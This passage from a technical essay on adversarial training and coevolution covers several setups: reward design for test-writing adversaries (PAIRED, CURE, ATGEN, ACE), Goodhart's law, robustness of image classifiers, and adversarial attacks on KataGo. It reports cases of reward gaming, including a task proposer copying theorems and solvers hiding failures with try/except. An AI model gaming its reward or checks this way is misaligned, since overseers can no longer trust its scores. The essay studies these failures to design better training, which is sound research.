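In the other two games, each player is a list of ten numbers, and the best solver is high on all ten. In the first, the contest depends on the number where the two players differ most. Noble reports that populations specialised in a few numbers at a time and that no true generalists evolved. In the second, the contest depends on the number where the players are most similar. This rule pushed objective quality down, and Noble says random drift does not explain the fall.

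In a version with two numbers per player, winning can make a solver worse. The number on which two players are closer decides the match, and the higher value wins. The search starts at (5, 5). The player (6, 3) beats it on the first number, where they differ by 1 rather than 2. The player (4, 4) then beats (6, 3) on the second number, where the gap is again 1 rather than 2. The search has now moved from (5, 5) to (4, 4), which is lower on both numbers. If (5, 5) came back, it would beat (4, 4), and the cycle could begin again.

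Cycles like this do not have to dominate a run. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed a simple algorithm that mutates one player at random and keeps the mutant if it beats its parent. They prove that this algorithm makes progress at a constant average speed in the two-number game. The number that decides a winning contest always goes up, while the other is as likely to rise as to fall, so on average a winning step improves both. Noble's slides describe a different set-up, in which populations compete on ten numbers. Together, the two accounts suggest that the contest rule alone doesn't determine whether quality rises.

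Funes and Pujals also consider less favourable games. If the winning steps exactly cancel out on average, the search wanders at random, and choosing the best of many mutants by tournament does not help. Such perfect balance should almost never occur. A game is more troubling if the average winning step leads towards players that lose to the starting point. Each generation then beats its parent, but the probability of losing to an early ancestor approaches one. A tournament among enough mutants avoids this problem because it favours the largest group of winning moves over the average.

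Opponents can also stop putting pressure on each other. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who take turns playing White. If they all deliberately lose as Black, each side wins half its games without playing well, and the arrangement may be hard for selection to break. Similarly, a population that predicts coin tosses can split into members who always call heads and members who always call tails. Each member scores 50% against fair coins, as a random guesser would, but anyone who noticed its habit could easily beat it.

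More varied opponents reduce the gap between winning and objective quality. In *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, Richter shows that success in a simple number game approaches objective quality when the sample of opponents is large and evenly covers the range of quality. With 100 opponents drawn from an evenly spread population of 400, the two measures looked similar. During an actual run, the sample is usually too small to cover the range.

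Designers can also keep old opponents. The "Hall of Fame" method saves the best individual of each generation and tests later generations against a sample of them, so that a solver gains nothing by forgetting how to beat the opponents its ancestors faced. Cartlidge points out that as the archive grows, current opponents count for less, and the process becomes more like ordinary evolution against fixed tests, which also tends to get stuck.

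Relative scores also make failure hard to notice. Coevolution can work without an objective measure of quality, but its users then have no outside standard by which to judge it, as Bader-Natal and Pollack observe in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*. They propose comparing the current population with the oldest one in memory, using all the stored opponents from the other side. Cartlidge illustrates the difficulty with A-levels, the school-leaving exams in England and Wales. Pass rates had risen for 21 years in a row, but the exams had changed too, so no one could tell from the rates whether students had improved. Giving a small group of students the same secret exam every year would provide better evidence.

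### Adversarial Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divides these failures into four types, of which adversarial Goodhart is the best known in this context. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart further by how a regulator and an agent behave.

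*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies the adversarial variant to people who adapt to an AI system in order to exploit it, such as spammers who change their messages to get past each new detection method. The spammers have their own aims, and the filter's designers did not invite them. They benefit when the filter passes a message it should have stopped, so they look for these errors.

An adversary that the designers install to make solvers fail gains a point from a false fail and nothing from a false pass, so it looks for false fails, while a spammer looks for false passes. The designers also choose the adversary's reward, decide what it can change, and can switch it off, but they have no such control over a spammer. Adversarial Goodhart is therefore a poor description of what goes wrong when an installed adversary exploits scoring errors. It is still a good reason to install one, because outsiders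 will eventually find the false passes.

The solver fits the definition better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial Goodhart" for a model in training that manipulates the proxy that scores it. The models in its experiments were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that its results may not extend to models that can. An installed critic that learns to mislead a judge is also close to Manheim and Garrabrant's case, because it influences the evaluator through persuasion.

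Two of the other types describe an ordinary test-choosing adversary more accurately. Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so that selecting on the proxy also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The drop from 0.90 to 0.58 in the lowest of 1,000 scores is an error of this type. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. A designer who knows the size of the errors and the number of tests searched can work out that a solver at 0.9 would typically get a lowest score of 0.65 in 100 tests.

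Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. An adversary that searches strange inputs may cause this. The statistical correction then fails, because the designer has measured the evaluator's errors only on ordinary inputs.

### Checking and averaging the scores

Defenders of adversaries can reply that scoring errors are an engineering problem, and this is true of some errors. Designers can average repeated measurements of a noisy score, and someone can check a test that looks wrong.

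Repeated scoring works when the errors are independent. With nine scores per test, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 0.1 to 0.033, and the expected lowest of 100 averages rises from 0.65 to 0.82. This takes 900 scores. Letting the adversary pick the lowest of 100 single scores and then scoring that test again takes only 101. The new score averages 0.9 because its error had no effect on which test was picked. The designers must discard the old score, because averaging it with the new one would bring back half the selected error.

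Neither method helps with a test that is wrong in the same way every time. A program that correctly returns 28 for February 2100 will fail test 4 no matter how often the system reruns the test. Averaging across different tests dilutes such an error, as it did in the suite of 100, but it also prevents the adversary from concentrating on a rare weakness.

For persistent errors, someone has to check the adversary's wins against the true goal, either by hand or with a trusted reference. This gets harder as the solvers improve. Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.02 throughout a run. When half the solvers are good, false fails make up about 2% of the adversary's wins. When 99% are good, they make up 71%, even though the evaluator's error rates haven't changed. If the checker then overlooks one false fail in ten and accepts every real failure, about 20% of the wins that survive the check are still wrong.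 The check is almost unnecessary at the start of the run but becomes the main safeguard later, and it works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the evaluator.

Checking the adversary's wins also doesn't catch false passes, because an adversary rewarded for the solver's failures never submits them. The designers therefore have to examine a sample of the solver's passes as well.

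## What the adversary is rewarded for

Designers can reduce the need to check an adversary's wins by changing what the adversary earns, so that fewer bad tests are worth submitting.

The simplest reward gives the adversary a point whenever the solver fails. Another is larger for harder tests but zero for a test that every attempt fails. A third is regret, the best achievable score on a test minus the solver's score. The adversary can also be rewarded for distinguishing good solvers from bad ones, gaining when good solvers pass its tests and losing when bad ones do.

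### Four payoffs applied to five tests

In the February example, program A applies the century rule and program B omits it. Test 3, which requires the answer 28 for 1900, correctly fails B. Test 4, which requires 29 for 2100, wrongly fails A. A fifth test could cover 1900 but have an empty list of accepted answers, so no program could pass it.

Suppose program A makes up a share p of the population and program B the rest, where 0 < p < 1. The table gives the adversary's average reward for each test. Difficulty within a range is one minus the pass rate, or zero if all programs pass or all fail. Regret is how much worse the population does on average than the better program on that test. The last column is the pass rate of good programs minus that of bad ones.

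| Test | Solver failure | Difficulty within a range | Regret | Telling good from bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (both programs pass) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (only A passes) | 1 − p | 1 − p | 1 − p | 1 |
| 4 (only B passes) | p | p | p | −1 |
| 5 (neither passes) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded when programs fail will offer only test 5, which earns it a full point every round, whatever programs are in the population. Every program then scores zero, so selection can't favor better programs and the solvers stop improving.

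Rewarding the adversary for regret, or for difficulty within a range, removes test 5 but not test 4. An impossible test like test 5 is easy to exclude because no solver passes it, but some solver usually passes a wrong test like test 4 by making the same mistake. Regret depends on the proxy score P, so B's pass on test 4 counts as proof that A could have done better.

These two rewards differ once one program has taken over. If every program is B, nothing passes test 3, so an adversary rewarded for difficulty within a range gets nothing for the test that would expose the bug. Regret still gives a full point for it, provided the comparison includes a solver like A. If every program is A, the range rule no longer rewards test 4, but regret still does as long as the comparison includes B. The range rule therefore tends to preserve whichever program has taken over, whether or not it is correct.

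Rewarding the adversary for telling good solvers from bad gives the best result, because only test 3 earns a reward and A wins outright. The reward equals 1 − a − b, where a is the rate of false passes and b is the rate of false fails. It is positive exactly when selecting on the tests raises the share of good solvers. But calculating the reward requires already knowing which solvers are good, and the tests were meant to provide that information.

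### PAIRED and regret

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret to reward an adversary that builds mazes. The aim was to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that could find its way through unforeseen layouts. Random layouts rarely contain long walls or corridors, and an adversary rewarded when the policy fails can wall off the goal.

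Their method, PAIRED, trains three neural networks. The *protagonist* is the policy the designers want to improve, the *antagonist* is a second policy that attempts the same mazes, and the environment-builder is the adversary. Each round has five steps:

1. The builder places the starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist attempts the maze several times, seeing only the area near it.
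3. The antagonist attempts the same maze several times.
4. The system subtracts the protagonist's reward from the antagonist's to estimate regret.
5. The builder and the antagonist both receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

In symbols, the formula is

REGRET^θ(π^P, π^A) = U^θ(π^A) − U^θ(π^P),

where θ is the layout, π^P and π^A are the two policies, and U^θ is the total reward a policy collects in that layout, with later rewards discounted.

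The builder gets no reward for a maze with an unreachable goal, because both policies score zero, or for a maze that both solve equally well. It earns most when the antagonist succeeds and the protagonist fails. Because quicker solutions earn more, the antagonist does best in easy mazes, so regret is highest on the easiest maze that the protagonist still can't solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the builder has to find a harder one.

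True regret compares the protagonist with the best possible policy, but PAIRED can compare it only with the antagonist. If neither policy can solve a maze yet, the builder gets no reward for it, even if the maze is solvable and would be useful later. To reduce noise, the experiments subtracted the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score, but this estimate can reward luck. On a task that any policy passes half the time by chance, the true regret is zero. But with four runs each, the antagonist's best score is 0.94 on average and the protagonist's mean is 0.5, so the estimated regret is 0.44.

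The theoretical case for regret concerns *minimax regret* policies, those whose largest regret over all environments is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the reward gap between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread of rewards within either group. Under these conditions, if some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then every minimax regret policy does too.

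For example, suppose successes earn between 90 and 100 and failures between 0 and 10. A policy that solves every solvable maze never has regret above 10. A policy that fails a solvable maze has regret of at least 80 there, so minimizing the maximum regret rules it out. Choosing the policy with the best worst-case score might not rule it out, because if even one maze is impossible, every policy's worst score is a failure.

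A second theorem shows that the protagonist reaches minimax regret if training settles at an equilibrium where the builder and antagonist could not do better even by changing their strategies together, but training is not guaranteed to settle at one.

Theorem 1 also takes the reward as given. In the February example, program C from the earlier game is the one that succeeds wherever success is possible. It passes all four original tests, including the wrong one about 2100. Minimax regret would therefore select C, even though C is wrong about 2100.

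In the maze experiments, the evaluator could see whether the policy reached the goal, so this problem did not arise. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random layouts and with an adversary rewarded when the protagonist failed. This last method used the same builder and protagonist as PAIRED but no antagonist. They ran training five times for each method and gave each trained policy ten attempts at each hand-designed maze, none of which it had seen in training.

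| Test maze | PAIRED | Adversary paid for failure | Random layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The three methods performed more similarly on easier layouts. During training, only PAIRED's mazes kept getting longer while remaining solvable. Adding populations of policies, and of adversaries rewarded when policies failed, did not help much.

In a further experiment, an adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The researchers capped the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds, raising the cap gradually. After that, the adversary rewarded for the robot's failure drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while PAIRED's adversary left the task possible. When the researchers then varied mass and friction, the robot trained with PAIRED performed better than the one trained against the other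 adversary.

These results are good evidence that regret stops an adversary from relying on impossible tests. They can't show how regret handles wrong tests, and an 18% success rate is still low.

### When regret stops teaching

Regret can also fail when every test is scored correctly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped corridor with the goal at one end of the crossbar. The policy cannot see which end. The correct end earns 1 and the wrong end earns −1, so guessing averages 0. A policy that always turned towards the goal in that corridor would earn 1, so the regret is 1.

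Suppose the adversary can also offer ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Regret on these mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for a policy that has learned nothing about them. An adversary rewarded for regret will therefore keep offering T-shaped corridors, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The policy can't do better than guessing in the corridors, and it never practises the mazes it could learn to solve. It is still a minimax regret policy, because no other policy has a smaller maximum regret.

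ReMiDi, the remedy from Beukman and colleagues, trains the policy against one adversary for a while and then starts another. The new adversary cannot offer levels that look the same to the policy as those already used. Training then changes the policy's behaviour only in situations that the earlier levels did not produce, so the earlier guarantee still holds.

"Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design" compared ReMiDi with a method that generates random levels and trains on those with the highest regret, calculated exactly. In one game, the policy had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary chose whether to reveal which it was. The reward was ten times larger when the answer was hidden, so those levels also had more regret. On them, both methods did no better than chance, about 1.6%. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi was always right, while the policy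 trained on regret alone was close to random because it had hardly ever seen such levels. The same happened with simulated walking robots when the adversary could also set tasks that required guessing an unobservable action. A four-legged robot then scored 257 on ordinary walking with ReMiDi and −50 with regret alone.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the problem, and they note that it has not been major in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy could often do well on every level, and another is that earlier methods estimated regret imperfectly, so they did not settle as firmly on the levels with the most regret. Beukman and colleagues expect the problem to become more important as tasks grow more complex and estimates of regret improve. The problem arises because regret measures how far the solver falls short of the best score, while designers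 want to know how much of that shortfall training can remove.

### Making wrong tests cost something

Regret also leaves wrong tests profitable, so designers need another way to discourage them. Suppose an audit catches test 4 with probability q and counts it as the adversary's loss, so the adversary earns nothing for it. Test 4 then pays (1 − q)p on average instead of p, while test 3 still pays 1 − p. The two are equally profitable when

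1 − p = (1 − q)p, which gives p = 1/(2 − q).

Without an audit, A's share is one half, as before. It rises to 67% if the audit catches half of the wrong tests and to 91% if it catches nine in ten. Even a fairly unreliable audit helps, but B's share falls to zero only if the audit catches every wrong test.

A and B stay in balance only if the copies of test 4 that escape the audit are as common as test 3. When q = 0.9, the adversary therefore offers test 4 in 91% of rounds. The audit rejects most of these copies, but half of the tests that get through are still wrong.

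Penalizing the adversary works better than only withholding its reward. If the adversary also loses a point each time the audit catches it, the expected reward for test 4 is (1 − q)p − q. At q = 0.5 this is never above zero, so the adversary does better with test 3 as long as any B remains. An audit that catches only half of the wrong tests is therefore enough for A to take over.

Either version works only if the audit rejects bad tests more often than good ones. If it also rejects test 3 with probability r, and the adversary then forfeits the reward but incurs no penalty, A's share becomes (1 − r)/[(1 − r) + (1 − q)]. When r equals q, the share returns to one half, however many tests the audit rejects.

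### Rewards for models that write tests

Designers face the same choices when they train language models to write tests for code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, pay the tester for telling good programs from bad. In their system, CURE, a single model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. The tester's reward is based on

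μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00.

Here p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct, p_01 is the probability that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and p_00 is the probability that an incorrect program passes an incorrect test. CURE assumes that correct programs pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. The first term therefore covers correct tests that incorrect programs fail, and the second covers incorrect tests that incorrect programs pass and correct programs fail.

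This is the payoff in the last column of the table. Under CURE's assumptions, good programs pass with probability p_u, and bad ones pass with probability p_u·p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives μ, which therefore equals 1 − a − b.

The formula came from studying how a system chooses between programs by picking the one that passes the most generated tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct program beating an incorrect one approaches 1 as the number of tests grows if and only if μ is positive. In their bound, the chance of a mistake falls roughly as e^(−μ²m/8) for m tests, so if μ doubles, a quarter as many tests are needed.

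To estimate μ for an individual test, CURE labels a program correct if it passes all the tests that came with the problem. Suppose six of the 16 programs are correct. A new test gets a reward of 7 if all six correct programs pass it and seven of the ten incorrect ones fail it. It gets −4 if at least one correct program fails it and four incorrect ones pass it. A test that every program fails gets zero.

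CURE needs no reference solution, but it uses the supplied tests to decide which programs are correct. If those tests contained the error about February 2100, CURE would label B-like programs correct on that point and reward the tester for agreeing with them. The coder's reward also comes entirely from the supplied tests, so mistakes in the generated tests do not affect it directly.

The researchers trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 4,500 problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the accuracy of the models' tests rose by 37.8 percentage points, and the accuracy of their code on a single attempt rose by 5.3 points. When a model used 16 of its own tests to choose among 16 of its own programs, accuracy rose by 9.0 points.

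The CURE paper also tested a simpler reward, given to the tester whenever all correct programs passed. This encourages easy tests, which incorrect programs pass too. With that reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of incorrect ones, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% under CURE's reward. If 80% of tests were correct in both cases, the simpler reward would require about 28% more tests to reach the same bound.

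The tester in Wang and colleagues' Code-A1 earns α times a validity score plus (1 − α) times a difficulty score. Validity is the share of its tests that run, don't repeat and have the right predicted answer. The difficulty score depends on how often the coder passes the new tests compared with those in a "Mistake Book" of tests the coder failed earlier. Because the coder also has to pass the stored tests, it gains less from fixing a new bug if an old one remains. But the system deletes a stored test once the coder passes it, so the book gives no lasting protection against forgetting.

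When α = 0, the tester is not penalized for predicting wrong answers, because Code-A1 corrects them. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this setting made training unstable. The researchers rated each tester by multiplying the accuracy of its tests by the share of planted bugs those tests caught. The rating was 7.14 at α = 0.5 and 3.94 at α = 0. At α = 1, where the reward depended only on validity, the tester wrote trivial tests that taught the coder little.

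The correction itself seems to have protected the coder. When the tester supplied only inputs and the reference solution supplied all the answers, the coder's average score fell only from 56.95% to 56.59%, while the tester's rating fell to 2.43. Other changes lowered the coder's score more, to 55.00% when the tester couldn't see the code it was attacking and to 55.78% without the Mistake Book.

Training with the full Code-A1 system gave slightly better results than training on human-annotated tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter coder scored 51.21% before training, 56.23% after training on human-annotated tests and 56.95% after training with Code-A1. The 7-billion-parameter coder scored 70.37% with human-annotated tests and 70.72% with Code-A1. The adversary worked about as well as the human-annotated tests, but it needed a reference solution for every problem.

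Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, reverse the roles. The solver is the test-writer, and the adversary is a code generator that supplies buggy programs. The system samples ordinary attempts at a problem and keeps those that pass the tester's current test but fail the full set of human-written ones. The tester's reward is

R = w_acc·R_acc + w_attack·R_attack + w_format·R_format,

where R_acc rewards a correct expected output, R_attack rewards a test that the buggy program fails, and R_format rewards a properly laid-out answer. The three weights are equal. The tester gets R_attack only if its expected output is correct, so a wrong answer forfeits the reward for the attack as well. A reference solution decides which outputs are correct.

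Li and colleagues compared several rewards in runs without the adversarial code generator. One gave credit for accuracy and for any input that would expose the bug if paired with the right output.

| What the tester earns a reward for | Correct expected outputs | Inputs that would expose the bug | Correct tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, plus any bug-exposing input | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
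| Successful attacks with correct outputs only | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |
| Accuracy, successful attacks and format | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% |

Rewarding the adversary for its inputs alone produced more inputs likely to break a program but also many more wrong answers, because the correct output for such inputs is often the hardest to work out. A reward for causing failures therefore pushes an adversary toward cases where its own answers are least reliable. The share of usable attacks stayed near 30% under all three rewards, so changing the reward mostly changed the kind of mistake the adversary made.

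With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the adversary modestly raised the share of tests that were correct and exposed a bug, from 34.02% to 36.99% in the best version. The share was 16.24% for UTGen, an earlier system trained on fixed examples. When Li and colleagues raised the maximum number of attempts to find a difficult program from 10 to 30, the share of bug-exposing inputs rose from 48% to 50%, but the accuracy of expected outputs fell from 74% to 71%.

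*ACE*, whose adversary writes only inputs, counts a crash or a timeout as a failure. It runs each input on 16 candidate programs. Inputs that break some but not all of the programs become good examples for training the adversary, and inputs that break none become bad examples. The system discards inputs that break all 16, because these often violate the problem's rules.

This is one way to reward difficulty only within a range. It removes the equivalent of test 5, along with any valid input that exposes a bug shared by every candidate. If each program independently has a 10% chance of handling a valid input correctly, all 16 will fail about 19% of the time, and the system will discard the input.

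Running without crashing is a weak proxy for correctness. A program could catch every error and print an arbitrary answer, and *ACE* warns that solvers may learn to hide their failures with try/except in this way. The system limits this by also running candidates on the problem's existing tests, which include correct outputs. A program enters the training set only if it passes at least 80% of those tests and runs without crashing on at least 30% of the adversary's inputs.

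*ACE* raised a 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success rate from 41.7% to 46.7% on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. In separate ablations on CodeContests, the full method scored 34.8%, compared with 30.7% when random tests replaced the adversary's and 24.9% when the adversary stopped learning. The full method scored much lower in the ablations than in the main results, so only comparisons within the ablations are informative. Models trained with ACE had higher first-attempt success rates than models trained with CURE in five of six comparisons. The exception was a set of basic Python problems, on which CURE scored 29.5% and ACE 28.8%.

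### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

None of these rewards directly measures how much a solver learns from a test. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries to get closer by rewarding a task-proposer for *gradient alignment*. A gradient describes how training on an example would change a model's parameters. If the gradients of two tasks point in similar directions, a small training step on one should also improve performance on the other. The proposer therefore gets a higher reward when its task's gradient aligns more closely with that of a reference task, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

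In one experiment, the proposer wrote coding tasks and never saw the reference, a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems. Over three runs, the solver's average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than when the proposer was rewarded for keeping difficulty within a range.

In another experiment, the proposer wrote theorems for the solver to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The system showed the proposer a theorem the solver had already proved and used the solver's proof as the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to propose the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures eligible for reward were near copies of the theorem in the prompt. A separate audit of round 39 found that 77.5% were exact copies apart from names and spacing. With the difficulty reward, the copying rate had fallen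 below 1% by round 40.

The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor, which shrinks as a conjecture's wording overlaps more with the original. Copying stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. With the difficulty reward, the solver had proved 2,010 target theorems in 150 rounds. It now matched that total in 93 rounds, using 40% less computing time, but by round 150 it had proved only slightly more, at 2,031. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the improvement came from combining novelty with alignment. Each of these results comes from a single run.

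Lean's proof checker kept the solver's score accurate throughout, but it didn't stop the proposer from exploiting its own reward. That reward was a proxy for how much a task would teach the solver, and copying raised it without making the tasks teach more. The novelty factor is also a proxy, since a proposer could reduce the overlap by rewording a theorem without changing the mathematics.

An earlier method, SOAR, measures learning more directly by training a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and testing whether the copy improves. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, every step required 16 extra training runs, and all 64 tasks in a group received the same reward. SOAR reached 42% coding accuracy after 109 GPU hours, compared with 59% for gradient alignment after 95. The reimplementation differed from the original in five ways and was run only once, so it may understate what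 SOAR can do. Even SOAR rewards improvement on a chosen set of reference problems, so the adversary's reward is still a proxy for the improvement designers want.

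## Adversarial training: flaws repaired and flaws the attacker cannot find

Training against an adversary can leave flaws in place even when the adversary has a sensible reward and a reliable evaluator. The solver may stop failing the adversary's tests because the flaws are gone, or because they now lie where that adversary doesn't find them. The fourth premise of the argument for opponents assumes that training reaches the first outcome more easily than the second. Researchers have tested this premise by again attacking solvers that already resist one attacker. They first studied image classifiers, and later Go programs and language models.

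### The min-max objective

A change to an image that a person would not notice can make a neural network mistake one object for another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what became the standard way to train against such changes. Ordinary training minimises a network's average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Their method minimises the average of the largest loss an attacker could cause:

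min_θ E_(z,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, z + δ, y) ].

Here z is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, δ the attacker's change, S the set of allowed changes and L the loss. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Changes that small don't turn a picture of a ship into one of a frog, so the tests are valid because the original label is still correct.

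Training alternates between an inner search and an outer update. The inner search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), looks for the worst allowed change to each image. It calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range, and repeats. The outer update adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, this update also reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks.

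If the largest loss on an image is small enough, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. This guarantee covers only the changes in S. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against changes of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit.

The guarantee also depends on the inner search. A real attacker finds some change A(z), which may not be the worst one, so

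L(θ, z + A(z), y) ≤ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, z + δ, y).

Training measures and reduces the loss the attacker finds, while the guarantee is about the highest loss any allowed change could cause. To see how large the gap might be, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better, though isolated changes with a higher loss could still exist. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly. It scored 50.0% against the seven-step attacker used in training and 45.8% against a twenty-step version, so it kept most of its robustness under a stronger search of the same kind.

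When the inner search was weak, with the attacker taking a single large step, the networks instead learned to handle only the narrow range of changes that step produced. They did badly on ordinary images and showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against a strong attacker ended up giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. The third premise failed there because the networks lacked the capacity for a fix.

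### Repaired or out of reach

For a given class of attacks, such as all the changes in S, a flaw is *repaired* when no attack in the class works any more. It is *out of reach* when some attack in the class still works but the training attacker fails to find it.

Suppose an attacker fools a network on 90 of 100 images before training and on 20 afterwards. The training score is 80% whether training repaired 70 flaws or only hid them from the attacker. A perfect search would distinguish the two cases, because it would fool the network on 20 images if the flaws were repaired and on 90 if they were only hidden.

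Every verdict behind that score can be correct. The error comes from using resistance to this attacker as a proxy for resistance to every allowed attack, and training on the proxy can widen the gap between the two. Testing 65,536 cases is enough to show whether a 16-input sorting network is correct. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker can set most of them to any of 17 levels, which gives up to 17^3,072 versions of one image. Without a mathematical proof, the only way to look for flaws that one search missed is to run a different search.

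### Published image defences under new attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, did this for nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018. The papers argued, without proof, that the defences withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that they left the attacker no useful direction to follow, but the changes that fool the network still existed. Some used operations with no gradient or a misleading one. Others added randomness, so that one measurement of the gradient revealed little, or ran such long calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. With attacks designed for these obstacles, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set.

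| Defence | Accuracy under the original paper's attack | Accuracy under the later attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up the image first | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 45.8% | 47% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The input then changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient methods don't apply. Adding adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. Under the later attack, the combination scored 30%, which is worse than the 47% for adversarial training without any encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a comparatively weak attacker and was not robust to a stronger one. By weakening the attacker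 during training, the encoding raised the training score even though the network learned less.

Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its result held. An undefended network scores about 0% under the same conditions, so this training repaired a real share of the flaws, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. The other defence, which trained partly on attacks prepared in advance against an earlier network, reached only 15% accuracy when the allowed changes were half as large, compared with over 70% for PGD training at that size.

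A defence's own results sometimes show that it has flaws the attack failed to find. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. But images prepared against a different network cut the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%, so the direct attack must have missed changes that worked. Similarly, an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.7 on a scale of 0 to 1, even though a change of just over 0.5 is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. Since a classifier can't recognise a grey square, the high accuracy must have been due to a weak attack.

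Researchers now routinely look for such traces. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) increases the number of attack steps from 10 to as many as 500. Two earlier training methods, MART and UIAT, degrade sharply as the attack gets longer, while the paper's own method, HICAT, remains the most accurate. This is useful evidence against a simple obstruction of the gradient, but weaker evidence of repair, because the longer attack is still a standard one that was not designed specifically for HICAT.

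### Go programs attacked again

Go is a cleaner test, since the rules determine who has won and any legal game is a valid test. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and beat it in 97% of games. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can defeat it. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large ring-shaped groups of stones and lets the adversary capture them. Human players easily learn to avoid this mistake.

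In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions containing such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then resumed the adversary's training against a defended version. This took 8% of the compute used on the defence and raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%.

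They also ran their own arms race over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. With moderate search, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained against. It also kept beating earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games against them. The fifth premise, that solvers keep their earlier fixes, therefore held.

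To test whether the type of neural network was the cause, Tseng and colleagues trained a third program from scratch using a transformer, the design used in language models, instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how new adversaries fared against all these programs. A visit is one step of the program's search before it moves, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's play becomes superhuman at 64 visits. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by their organisation, FAR.AI.

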